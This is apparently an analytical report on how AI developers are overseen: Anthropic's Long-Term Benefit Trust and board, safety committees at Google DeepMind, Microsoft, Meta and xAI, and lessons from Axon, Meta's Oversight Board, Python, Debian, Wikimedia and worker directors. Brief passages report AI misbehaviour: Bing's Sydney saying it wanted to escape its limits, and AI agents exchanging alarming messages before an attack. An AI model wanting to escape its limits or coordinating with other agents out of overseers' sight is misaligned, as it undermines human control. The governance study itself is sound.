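### Who can change the trust's powers

Anthropic always meant the trust to be changeable, because the company regarded it as an experiment. Before the listing there were three ways to make a major change:

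- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could impose it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe".

The supermajority grew as the trust gained seats. Older accounts give 75% and 85%, apparently for the earlier and later stages. Outsiders could not easily check either figure. In the charter, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting its share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement that may limit how the trust picks directors was not public either.

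The older percentages date from before Anthropic had Class E or Class F shares, so they are a poor guide to who can overrule the trust now. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule it together. The founders can't do it alone because their 50.1% carries no vote on Class T directors. The final prospectus also sets separate conditions for amending the trust's share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

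The founders' share of the general vote protects the trust from outside investors, because nobody can assemble a majority against the founders, let alone a supermajority. An activist fund that wanted faster releases could not outvote them. But the founders' share also makes the trust depend on the people it is supposed to check. Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and could use their votes to help the founders overrule the trust.

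### A slow start

The trust has been slow to use its rights. Anthropic wrote a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021 and planned for it to elect its first director in 2023. At the end of 2023, the company told TheWrap that the trust elected one of its five directors. The first director the trust chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Hastings followed in 2025.

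The trust was to gain its board majority in stages. Under an earlier charter, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TheWrap reported that Anthropic had raised or been promised about $7 billion by late 2023, so the trust may have been able to claim a majority long before it had one. But the board had to declare that the company had reached the target, so the directors who would lose their majority controlled the timing. Anthropic defended the gradual approach by arguing that a young company works better with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

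On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Outsiders disagreed about which four it meant. Anthropic had said publicly that the trust chose Kreps and Hastings, but it hadn't said so about Liddell, who joined in February. loops counted Liddell as the trust's choice by elimination. Kingston at first did the same, then decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

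That majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and his seat was still empty in early October. During those months, with at most three trust-appointed directors on a board of six, Anthropic prepared to go public and added the founders' share to its plans. Dario Amodei probably couldn't have broken a tie over the share because of his own interest in it, so three directors firmly opposed to it might have blocked it. There is no public sign that anyone objected, and some of the trust's directors may have welcomed the share as protection against investors.

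A board vacancy of several months is harder to excuse when one seat decides who has the majority than at an ordinary company, where such gaps aren't unusual because finding a good director takes time. The Trust also had vacancies, with only three of its five seats filled between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's appointment.

### The February 2026 policy change

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023. In it, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how people in the field compared such promises to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. A longtime critic of the company recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them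 to a mast.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a right to be consulted but no vote. The board presumably approved the change. According to Anthropic's own account two months later, directors appointed by the trust did not yet have a majority at the time.

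Neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have published what the trust advised or how individual directors voted. The trustees may have agreed with management that a pause by one company would only give its rivals the lead, or they may have objected and lost the argument. The difference matters a great deal for judging the trust, and a short public statement from the trustees would have settled it. In either case, the trust did not prevent management from loosening one of the company's own strictest limits, the kind of decision that Anthropic had expected the trust to concern itself with.

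### The board's safety and risk committee

The trust chose Narasimhan, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, and if loops is right it also chose the other, Liddell. In that case, the trust has a more direct connection to safety decisions than it had in 2023, because trustees who own no shares in the company chose the two people who study safety most closely.

The committee has little technical knowledge of AI, unlike OpenAI's, which includes Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan's years in a heavily regulated industry could make him good at asking whether a test shows what managers think it shows, but he and Liddell still need someone to tell them which tests to worry about. They can't safely rely on management's written reports alone, since the evaluator METR judged Anthropic's risk report in October far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

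No public record shows the committee or the trust delaying a release. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's directors about this under oath, whereas Kolter was questioned about his committee in Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic's committee may have privately done as much as Kolter's, or nothing.

### Co-option

In October, four of Anthropic's six directors had joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, a share (called co-option) of 0.67. The other two were Amodei and his sister, so the share was 1 among the directors who might check him.

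However, the trust picked three of those four, which should make them less indebted to Amodei than directors he chose himself. But Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees have to consult Amodei before they elect new ones. He has no veto, and consulting him can help the trustees avoid someone the company can't work with, but it also gives him a say in who chooses most of the board.

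### Is it a real check?

The best argument for the trust is that nobody else has comparable rights at a leading developer. At Meta or SpaceX, a founder who loses a board vote can replace the directors. Anthropic's founders can replace only three of seven, and the trust can replace directors who stop challenging management. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and points to the trustees' independence from managers and investors. The trust's power may also influence management even if the trust never uses it, because a chief executive who knows that the trust can change the majority has a reason to take its advice seriously. Outsiders would never see the result.

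Outsiders can't tell whether managers respect or ignore an unused power. The available evidence is mostly unfavourable. The trust took years to get its majority, lost it within weeks, and left the seat empty while the company redesigned its voting structure. This doesn't show that the trust can't act, but trustees who cared about using their power would probably have filled the seat faster.

The hardest test of the trust's control would be the dismissal of Anthropic's chief executive. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, spent the weekend of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI assuring investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to the company while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She said stability was a key aim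 of the design, but when TheWrap raised the possibility of a similar crisis at Anthropic, she replied, "Yes, I think we could."

If the four directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board, since their shares elect the other three directors. They could also ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Rival developers would hire anyone who left, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023. The four directors would need a convincing explanation on the first day and the support of at least some founders.

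Holding back a model would be easier, because it would threaten nobody's job, but it could be expensive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a delay of some months, but directors would know that it had made these commitments assuming rapid growth. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain if it does.

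In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others. It justified the failsafe by saying that people rarely get something like this right the first time. In the 2026 filing it defended the founders' voting power by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. That may be true of these seven people, but this defence relies on public trust in the managers, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to make less necessary.

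The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. Public shareholders would then elect the three other directors, and Reuters reports that the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, which make a takeover harder. The trust would keep its four seats, and founders and employees could no longer overrule it. However, thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the company will have made its most dangerous decisions before the trust has its greatest control.

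## How do safety committees appointed by management work?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit or trust above them. Management at each company chooses the employees and executives who review its models for safety. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, these reviewers have only the power that management gives them, and management can usually take it back.

### The committees at four developers

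Google DeepMind has described its committees in the most detail. According to its *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams that run them. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems.

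Both councils seem mainly to give advice. The Launch Review forum has the power to hold back a model, since it "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The report doesn't name the forum's chair or mention any model the forum has refused.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets stricter rules for models that reach listed levels of ability at which they could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The company may release such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, so the model should wait if the reviewers can't agree. But the framework doesn't identify this function, which could be a committee or a single executive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticised it for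 not explaining who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

The framework also allows reviewers to consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much risk. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer reasons this way, they could all end up with safeguards as weak as those of the least careful developer.

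Less is public about Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Semafor reported in 2023 that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had published a 27-page document on applying the company's AI principles to its products. Microsoft also had a committee, AETHER, that advised its leaders on AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safety frameworks published by Meta and xAI, but it is unclear who applies them.

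| Developer | Who reviews models | Can they stop a release? | Who oversees AI risk on the parent company's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Launch Review forum, with advice from two councils that executives lead | The forum approves releases | The full board, with some risks assigned to committees |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and other staff | Unclear; AETHER only advised | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
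| Meta | Internal reviewers | Only if management agrees | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Internal reviewers | Only if Elon Musk agrees | No known AI safety committee |

### Should Alphabet's board have an AI committee?

Directors can overrule managers, but they have to know when to do so. In 2026 SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works with investors, asked Alphabet on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan to make its board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. SHARE argued in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) that no Alphabet committee had this job, while Microsoft and Meta had written it into committee charters. It also objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter in October 2025. Alphabet was then setting up a separate Risk and Compliance Committee after settling a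 shareholder lawsuit.

In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the directors replied that the whole board oversees AI because it affects every part of the business, and that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible". They have a point, since a single committee might treat AI as a legal compliance matter while the full board decided how fast to develop it. But when ten directors share the responsibility, no particular director has to read the safety tests. Alphabet also has the AGI Futures Council, which brings directors and senior managers together to discuss advanced AI, but Google describes its role as giving recommendations.

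All ten shareholder proposals failed at Alphabet's meeting on 5 June, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, so together they could defeat any proposal. The charter SHARE wanted would have been a modest improvement in any case. Meta has such a charter, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors who apply it.

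### Google's council of outsiders

In late March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside advisers, including technology experts and ethicists. DIGIT reported that the council was to meet four times that year and make recommendations on questions such as military uses of AI and how AI could help authoritarian governments.

The choice of members was controversial from the start. One was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another worked for a drone company. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter calling for James's removal because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed their petition, according to Common Dreams (2019). Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, resigned. Google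 closed the council on 4 April, about ten days after announcing it, saying that it "can't function as we wanted".

The council never had a chance to disagree with Google about a product, so its failure shows little about whether outside advisers can influence a product. It does show how much depends on the first appointments, and that employees can force management to change course when enough of them act together, as OpenAI's staff did with their board in 2023. Google's employees used that power against an advisory body, and management gave way within days.

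### A safety board that a test went around

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on its search engine, Bing, in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. Microsoft bypassed the board and went ahead against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper that summarised a New Yorker investigation.

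OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the Indian test through any formal channel. Tasha McCauley, who was then on the board, learned of it in conversation after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. It isn't clear how much Altman knew. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the test hadn't used GPT-4, but admitted that it had after The New Yorker published its findings.

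Fortune (2023) reported that some users in India appeared to have come across the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, months before its wider launch in February 2023. After that launch, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its limits. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Nobody can know whether the joint board would have found the problem, but it could have asked what had happened in India.

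The joint board had the right to review releases but no way to enforce it. Microsoft ran Bing, so its managers could start a test without any action by the board. A company could prevent this by having its software block engineers from releasing a model to the public until the committee has recorded its consent. Small trials need this check as much as full launches do, because managers can easily persuade themselves that a trial doesn't count as a release. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company skip a full assessment of a model's abilities for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, but its governance function must still accept the risk.

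### Why Axon's advisers resigned

The best-documented case of a company overriding its ethics advisers is that of Axon, a police supplier that makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras. In the late 2010s it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board formally met twice a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided staff.

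The members of Axon's ethics board knew that they could only advise, and Axon sometimes took their advice. In 2019 it agreed to keep facial recognition out of its body cameras. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot study of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted 8–4 against it, according to AI News.

A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan to place such drones in schools and other possible targets. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan before consulting the board. Axon's operating principles required that consultation. On 6 June, nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence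 the company.

Their resignations had more effect than their vote. PBS reported that Axon halted the drone plan, though Smith had defended it only days earlier as a way to save lives. But members can apply this kind of pressure only once. Later that year Axon announced a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Axon has since bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup.

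These people also had fairly little to lose by leaving, because attending both formal meetings earned them only $15,000 a year on top of their main careers. An employee on a management committee who resigned in protest could lose a salary, valuable shares and the trust of future employers in a small industry.

### Meta's Oversight Board

One company has given an outside body the last word on something. Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up, and Meta has to carry out its rulings. Meta pays for the board indirectly:

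1. Meta puts several years' money into a trust and appoints the trustees.
2. The trust funds a separate company.
3. That company hires the board's members, who work part-time.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes Meta's Oversight Board as having 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. A formation committee chose the first members, and a committee of the board selects new ones. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. Meta's managers therefore can't easily punish members for an unwelcome ruling, though Meta could eventually decline to refill the trust that funds the board.

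The board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model or changes a product, which probably explains why Meta was willing to obey it. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying an important model could lose it customers and a great deal of money. Even a binding contract has limits, because a developer with a model worth billions might prefer to break the contract and pay damages.

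### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues set out five decisions that a company faces when it creates an ethics board. They define an ethics board as any group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so their analysis also covers internal safety committees.

A committee could advise directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. Google's council was meant to discuss broad questions, so it might never have reviewed a particular release. No body in the three cases seems to have been a formal contact for whistleblowers. Such a contact might have helped someone raise the India test with directors.

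An outside body can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, and its members are freer to disagree with the company. Members of an internal committee get information more easily and understand how the company works, but management can disband the committee. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI drew on both companies' knowledge, but that didn't help because the test didn't go through the board.

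Schuett and colleagues recommend that a special committee choose the first members if nobody else has enough time and expertise. The board itself should choose later members, which makes it more independent, and nobody should be removed for the substance of a decision. Better preparation might have saved Google's council, although any panel with a wide range of political views could have provoked a protest.

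A committee's voting and meeting rules can matter as much as its formal powers. A committee that needs a very large majority to act, or can't call an urgent meeting, will often do nothing. Axon's board did vote on the pilot study, but it had only two scheduled meetings a year, so it depended on the company to consult it when plans changed.

A board needs money and reliable information. Managers may withhold facts, exaggerate them or bury them in long documents, so members should check what managers tell them against other sources.

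| | Google's 2019 council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on AI ethics | Advise on policing technology | Rule on posts | Review model launches |
| Legal form | Outside panel | Outside panel | Trust and separate company | Internal |
| Members | Eight, chosen by Google | Twelve, the first chosen by Axon's directors | 22 in 2023 | Not named in Google's report |
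| Decisions | Recommendations | Recommendations | Binding on Meta | Approval needed for release |
| Resources | Four meetings planned | Two formal meetings a year and outside staff | $20 million a year | Not stated in Google's report |

In the table, the only outside body with binding power does not deal with AI models, and the only body that approves models is inside the company. Schuett and colleagues expected this because they thought few companies would agree to such a strong outside check. They rely on reasoning and a few examples, so their framework is more useful for finding weak points in a design than for predicting how much safer a company will become. They also warn that an ethics board mostly supports or repeats work that other parts of a company should be doing.

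### Expertise and the cost of objecting

Management committees are good at daily work. Google DeepMind checks whether a model has gained important abilities after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour). Part-time directors couldn't keep up with these checks. Employees can ask a colleague to rerun a test, and they are more likely than an outsider to notice an odd result. An earlier review committee at DeepMind played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett and colleagues.

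Under the friendly-boards model, the chief executive may also be franker with such a committee than with a strict board, which helps the committee discover problems. It is less suited to settling a serious dispute, because its members' pay, promotion and standing depend on the people whose plans they would be blocking. Ibrahim and King work for Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They may be willing to tell him no, and he may want them to, but outsiders cannot check.

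Career worries probably matter most when a delay would be expensive. A reviewer who blocks the company's main release for three months upsets the chief executive, investors and thousands of colleagues who own shares. The reviewer could easily settle for a few extra safeguards and approve the release, without ever deciding to put career before safety.

Management can also change the standard that a committee applies. Google DeepMind's council judges projects by Google's AI Principles. In 2025 Google dropped the principles' commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The council could then approve projects it would previously have had to reject. SHARE complained that shareholders couldn't tell whether Alphabet's board had known about the change.

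### Auditors who report to the board

A company could keep its committees of experts and have somebody else check that they do their job. In Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the proposal is to use internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board. Large companies already use them to check their financial controls. Under a common model of risk management, the work has three layers:

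1. The teams that build and sell products manage the risks they create.
2. Specialists, such as a safety team, set standards and challenge those teams.
3. Internal auditors check whether the first two layers work and tell the board.

At an AI developer, a management safety committee would normally belong to the second layer. The auditors could compare a list of every model in use with a list of the committee's approvals, and an auditor might have found the India test that way. They could also check whether staff ran the tests the developer committed to in its safety framework, and whether anyone kept a bad result from the committee. These checks wouldn't require them to decide whether a model is safe.

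Schuett argues that AI developers particularly need internal audit because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and companies don't seem to follow good practice in managing risk. He also recognises that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand the technology may miss bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that outside auditors may be more independent, but each person a developer lets in makes it harder to protect its secrets. The paper also considers how much technical information auditors should see and how often they should report.

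Bank risk officers seemed to do more good when they reported to the board, which gives some support to Schuett's proposal. But internal auditors have a different job, and nobody has measured their effect on AI safety. Auditors would also need protection from management. The board could require its own consent before anyone dismisses the head of audit or cuts the audit budget, and it could give the chairs of safety committees the same protection. This would cost little and would not need shareholder approval, but a chief executive could still pass over an awkward colleague for promotion.

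Auditors can help only if the directors who receive their reports act on them. At Alphabet, auditors would normally report to the audit committee, which the board has declined to make formally responsible for AI.

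## Do elected or community seats improve oversight?

Founders, existing directors, trustees or managers choose the people who oversee management at AI developers. Staff, users or contributors could elect some of these people instead. An elected director wouldn't need the chief executive's approval to stay on the board, and might hear about problems that managers leave out of their reports.

No leading commercial AI developer is known to have tried elected or community seats, and as of early December 2026 none appears to have a director elected by its staff, its users or the public. The closest evidence comes from software projects and charities that hold elections, and from workplaces where employees have their own directors or safety representatives.

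### Who votes at AI organisations

OpenAI still appoints its directors, including the two bank chiefs who joined in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The public can now buy voting shares in Anthropic, but the founders can outvote public shareholders on general matters (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's employees hold special voting shares but don't elect a director.

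Volunteer research groups don't necessarily elect their boards. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group that built open language models, and became a nonprofit in 2023. BigScience brought together more than 1,000 researchers, who trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. Neither is known to have let its contributors elect a governing board. LAION, which publishes large datasets for training AI, is a German registered association. Under German law, the members of such an association appoint its board unless its statutes provide otherwise, so LAION's members may elect its leaders. But only formal members would vote, not everyone who contributes to its datasets or uses them.

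Some foundations that host AI software call themselves communities but give most of their board seats to companies that pay. The PyTorch Foundation supports PyTorch, a free toolkit that many developers use to build models. Its charter, amended in January 2026 and included in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, allocates governing board seats mainly by fees.

| Type of member | Yearly fee | Seats on the governing board | Who fills them |
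|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One for each member | The member company |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members | The board, from members' nominees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | One for every ten members, up to three | The board, from members' nominees |
| Associate (nonprofits) | None | One, if the board allows it | The board, from members' nominees |
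| Technical Advisory Council | Not applicable | One, for its chair | The council |

The people who write PyTorch's code have at most an indirect say on the governing board. The technical body of each participating project appoints one voter to the Technical Advisory Council, where representatives of the Platinum and Gold members also vote. The council elects its chair, who gets one seat on the board.

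This arrangement suits the board's role. The board approves the budget and protects the trademark but has no role in technical decisions, except that four-fifths of its members can replace PyTorch's lead maintainer. It has no power over what companies do with the software, so it can't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model built with PyTorch. A related body, LF AI & Data, lists a General Member Representative among its elected officers, but the person in that role works for the technology company Futurewei.

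### How Python and Debian elect and remove leaders

Two older software communities have given their contributors much more power. Python is a programming language that most AI researchers use. Its founder, Guido van Rossum, led it until he stepped down in 2018, and a five-member Steering Council now has broad authority over it. The core team, the trusted volunteers who manage the project, elects a new council after each feature release. Python's *PEP 13* (2018) sets out the rules:

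- Core team members vote anonymously, giving each candidate between zero and five stars.
- No more than two council members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates do, the lowest-ranked of those three loses the seat to the candidate in sixth place.
- If a council member changes jobs and breaks this limit, someone has to resign.
- One core team member can call for a vote of no confidence, and another must second it within a week. Two-thirds of those who vote can then remove one council member or the whole council.
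- The council can't change these rules by itself. That takes two-thirds of the votes cast by the core team.

The limit on employers guards against one company's staff winning a majority of the council just because they are numerous and well known. An AI developer couldn't copy it for staff seats, because all the voters would have the same employer. It could instead bar executives from standing, or stop one department from taking every seat.

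Python's rules also let leaders influence who gets to vote. A new core team member needs two-thirds support from the existing team, and the council can veto the choice. Managers at an AI developer would have more influence, because they decide whom to hire and dismiss.

Debian, a free operating system, has about 1,000 developers, who elect a project leader every year. Its constitution also lets them recall the leader, or override one of the leader's decisions without removing the leader. The power to override could suit a safety dispute better, because reversing a single release decision threatens far fewer jobs than dismissing a chief executive, which can put a whole company at risk, as it did at OpenAI.

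In 2006, Debian's developers voted on whether to recall their elected leader, Anthony Towns. He had become involved in Dunc-Tank, an unofficial group that planned to raise donations to pay release managers so that the next version would be ready on time. Byfield, in *Recall proposal puts Debian leader in dunc-tank*, warned that the recall itself could delay the release more than the remaining software bugs. The recall failed. According to Debian's *Results for General Resolution* (2006), 48 voters preferred recalling Towns, barely enough to meet the quorum of 47.4, and 277 preferred further discussion. A small group could therefore force a vote but could not come close to winning it. This offers some reassurance that factions would not constantly topple elected leaders, although volunteers arguing over donations have much less at stake than the staff of an AI company.

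### Wikipedia's elected trustees

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, is more like a company than Python or Debian, because its board appoints a chief executive who manages paid staff. The board has twelve seats. It fills five itself, reserves one for Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and gives six to candidates chosen by volunteers and affiliated groups. Wikipedia's volunteers call these votes elections, but Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explain in *The election that isn't* that they are formally only recommendations to the board, which makes the appointments.

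In December 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation's board removed James Heilman, an emergency doctor whom volunteers had elected that year. The bylaws let a majority of trustees remove any member, with or without a reason, and at first the board gave none. Pete Forsyth, a Wikipedia volunteer who had briefly stood for the board, complained that eight trustees "with little accountability" had overruled several hundred volunteers. He said Heilman had won more support votes than any other trustee in the foundation's history.

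In explaining his dismissal, Heilman said he had informed himself by talking to trusted staff and volunteers, while the board's eventual statement referred to expectations about trustees' conduct and confidentiality. *WMF Board dismisses community-elected trustee* (2015), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, described the underlying difficulty that elected trustees need to consult the people who chose them, but doing so can look like a breach of confidence. A reader's comment below the article, relying on second-hand accounts, claimed that Heilman had for months been refused financial documents that other trustees could see.

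Heilman later attributed the dismissal partly to having pressed for more openness about the "Knowledge Engine", a proposed search project. The Signpost's *WMF in limbo as decision on Tretikov nears* (2016) recounts that, in the two months after the dismissal, a newly appointed trustee, Arnnon Geshuri, resigned after an outcry from volunteers, and a grant for the Knowledge Engine became controversial. The foundation's chief executive, Lila Tretikov, resigned in February 2016. Motherboard reported that her resignation followed weeks of revolt on social media and mailing lists over the foundation's lack of openness about its search plans.

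Crediting the elected seat with Tretikov's departure would be too generous, because Heilman was one of ten trustees and was off the board by then, and the volunteers had other grievances. The board may also have had good reasons for dismissing him that it couldn't publish. But his dismissal drew volunteers' attention to the board just before the argument over the search project peaked, and in 2017 they elected him again. An appointed director has no voters who might object to a dismissal or reverse it.

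Wikimedia's board could remove Heilman because it formally appointed the foundation's trustees. If a class of members had elected him, only those members could have removed him under Florida law, which governs the foundation, as another reader of The Signpost pointed out. If an AI developer's board formally appointed whoever the staff voted for, it could remove that director just as easily.

#### Choosing the candidates

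The foundation's board has since taken more control over who can stand. In 2020 it removed the requirement for community voting from the bylaws. It also narrowed a rule that community and affiliate seats must always form a majority of the board, not counting Wales's seat, so that the rule now applies only when the board appoints a trustee of its own choice. Wales had said he would support the changes only if they explicitly included community voting, but the board passed them unanimously without it.

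Voting continued anyway. In 2025, affiliated groups shortlisted six of twelve eligible candidates for two open seats. On 3 October, five days before voting was due to begin, the board removed two of the six under a review policy it had adopted two days earlier. The policy covers legal problems, conflicts of interest and risks to the foundation's reputation.

One of the two candidates, Lane Rasberry, said the board had cited a lack of experience in community decision-making. Samuel Klein, a former trustee, replied that Rasberry had edited Wikipedia for more than 15 years. Over 200 people signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many promised a boycott. The vote went ahead with four candidates, and Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński won (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*).

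The board had an argument for vetting candidates before the vote, since it would have checked the winners afterward anyway, and rejecting someone who had just won would have been worse. But the directors whom an elected trustee is supposed to challenge shouldn't decide, at the last minute and under a new policy, who can run. Heilman proposed that an independent group of elected volunteers oversee eligibility. Its members would sign confidentiality agreements so that the foundation's lawyers could show them the evidence.

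In July 2026 the board proposed stricter requirements for future candidates. According to The Signpost (2026), volunteers who don't already hold some office would no longer be able to stand. This might produce more experienced trustees, but it would also favour people who already get on well with the institution.

### What happens when workers elect directors

In several European countries, workers elect some company directors. Germany's system is the best known. Medium-sized companies there must give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the chair, whom shareholders can effectively choose, breaks ties.

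The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because companies that have them also differ from other companies in size, age and industry. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, addresses this by comparing German stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after a change in the law in August 1994. Until then, these corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats, whatever their size. The new law dropped the requirement for corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but only for those founded after it took effect. Most slightly older corporations had to keep their worker directors permanently. The paper also checks its results against limited liability companies, which the new law didn't affect in the same way.

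Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or workers' share of the company's income, and no clear effect on profits or borrowing costs. Companies with worker directors, if anything, invested more in buildings and machinery, and they outsourced less of their work. These results go against the common fear that worker directors would take money out of the company and scare investors away. They also give little support to hopes that a minority of seats transforms a company.

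The study didn't measure safety, and the companies in it were mostly far smaller than a leading AI developer. German worker directors also have strong unions and works councils behind them, which a single elected director at an American AI company would lack. Still, the companies with worker directors fared no worse financially, so the study doesn't support an AI developer's claim that investors wouldn't tolerate staff seats.

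### Safety representatives in British factories

More direct evidence on safety comes from British workplaces, where unions can appoint safety representatives and ask for a joint safety committee with managers. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl used a 1990 government-backed survey of manufacturing plants to compare injury rates under different safety arrangements, allowing for other differences between the plants. Plants where unions chose all the employee members of a joint committee had about half the rate of serious injuries of plants where managers handled safety alone, a difference of roughly five injuries a year for every 1,000 workers.

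Theo Nichols, David Walters and Ali Tasiran reanalysed the same survey in 2007 because they doubted some of the earlier statistical methods. They still concluded that safety committees were better when unions chose at least some of the members. The finding is therefore fairly robust to the method, but both studies use a single survey taken at one time. Unions may have been strongest at plants whose managers already cared about safety, which would make the committees look more useful than they were. The committees could also look less useful than they were if unions pushed for them after bad accidents, or if representatives encouraged injured workers to report accidents.

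Factory workers can see an unguarded machine, and they are the ones who get hurt. At an AI developer, the people most at risk are mainly outside the company, while some staff would lose money from a delay. The comparison between types of committee is still useful. Employees discussed safety with managers under both types, but the members whom managers hadn't chosen seemed to make more difference. The management committees at Google DeepMind and other developers include many employees, but managers choose them.

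### What staff directors would know

The best argument for a staff seat is that it gives the board a source of information the chief executive doesn't control. An OpenAI employee alarmed by the messages AI agents sent one another before the Hugging Face attack could have told an elected director without going through a manager.

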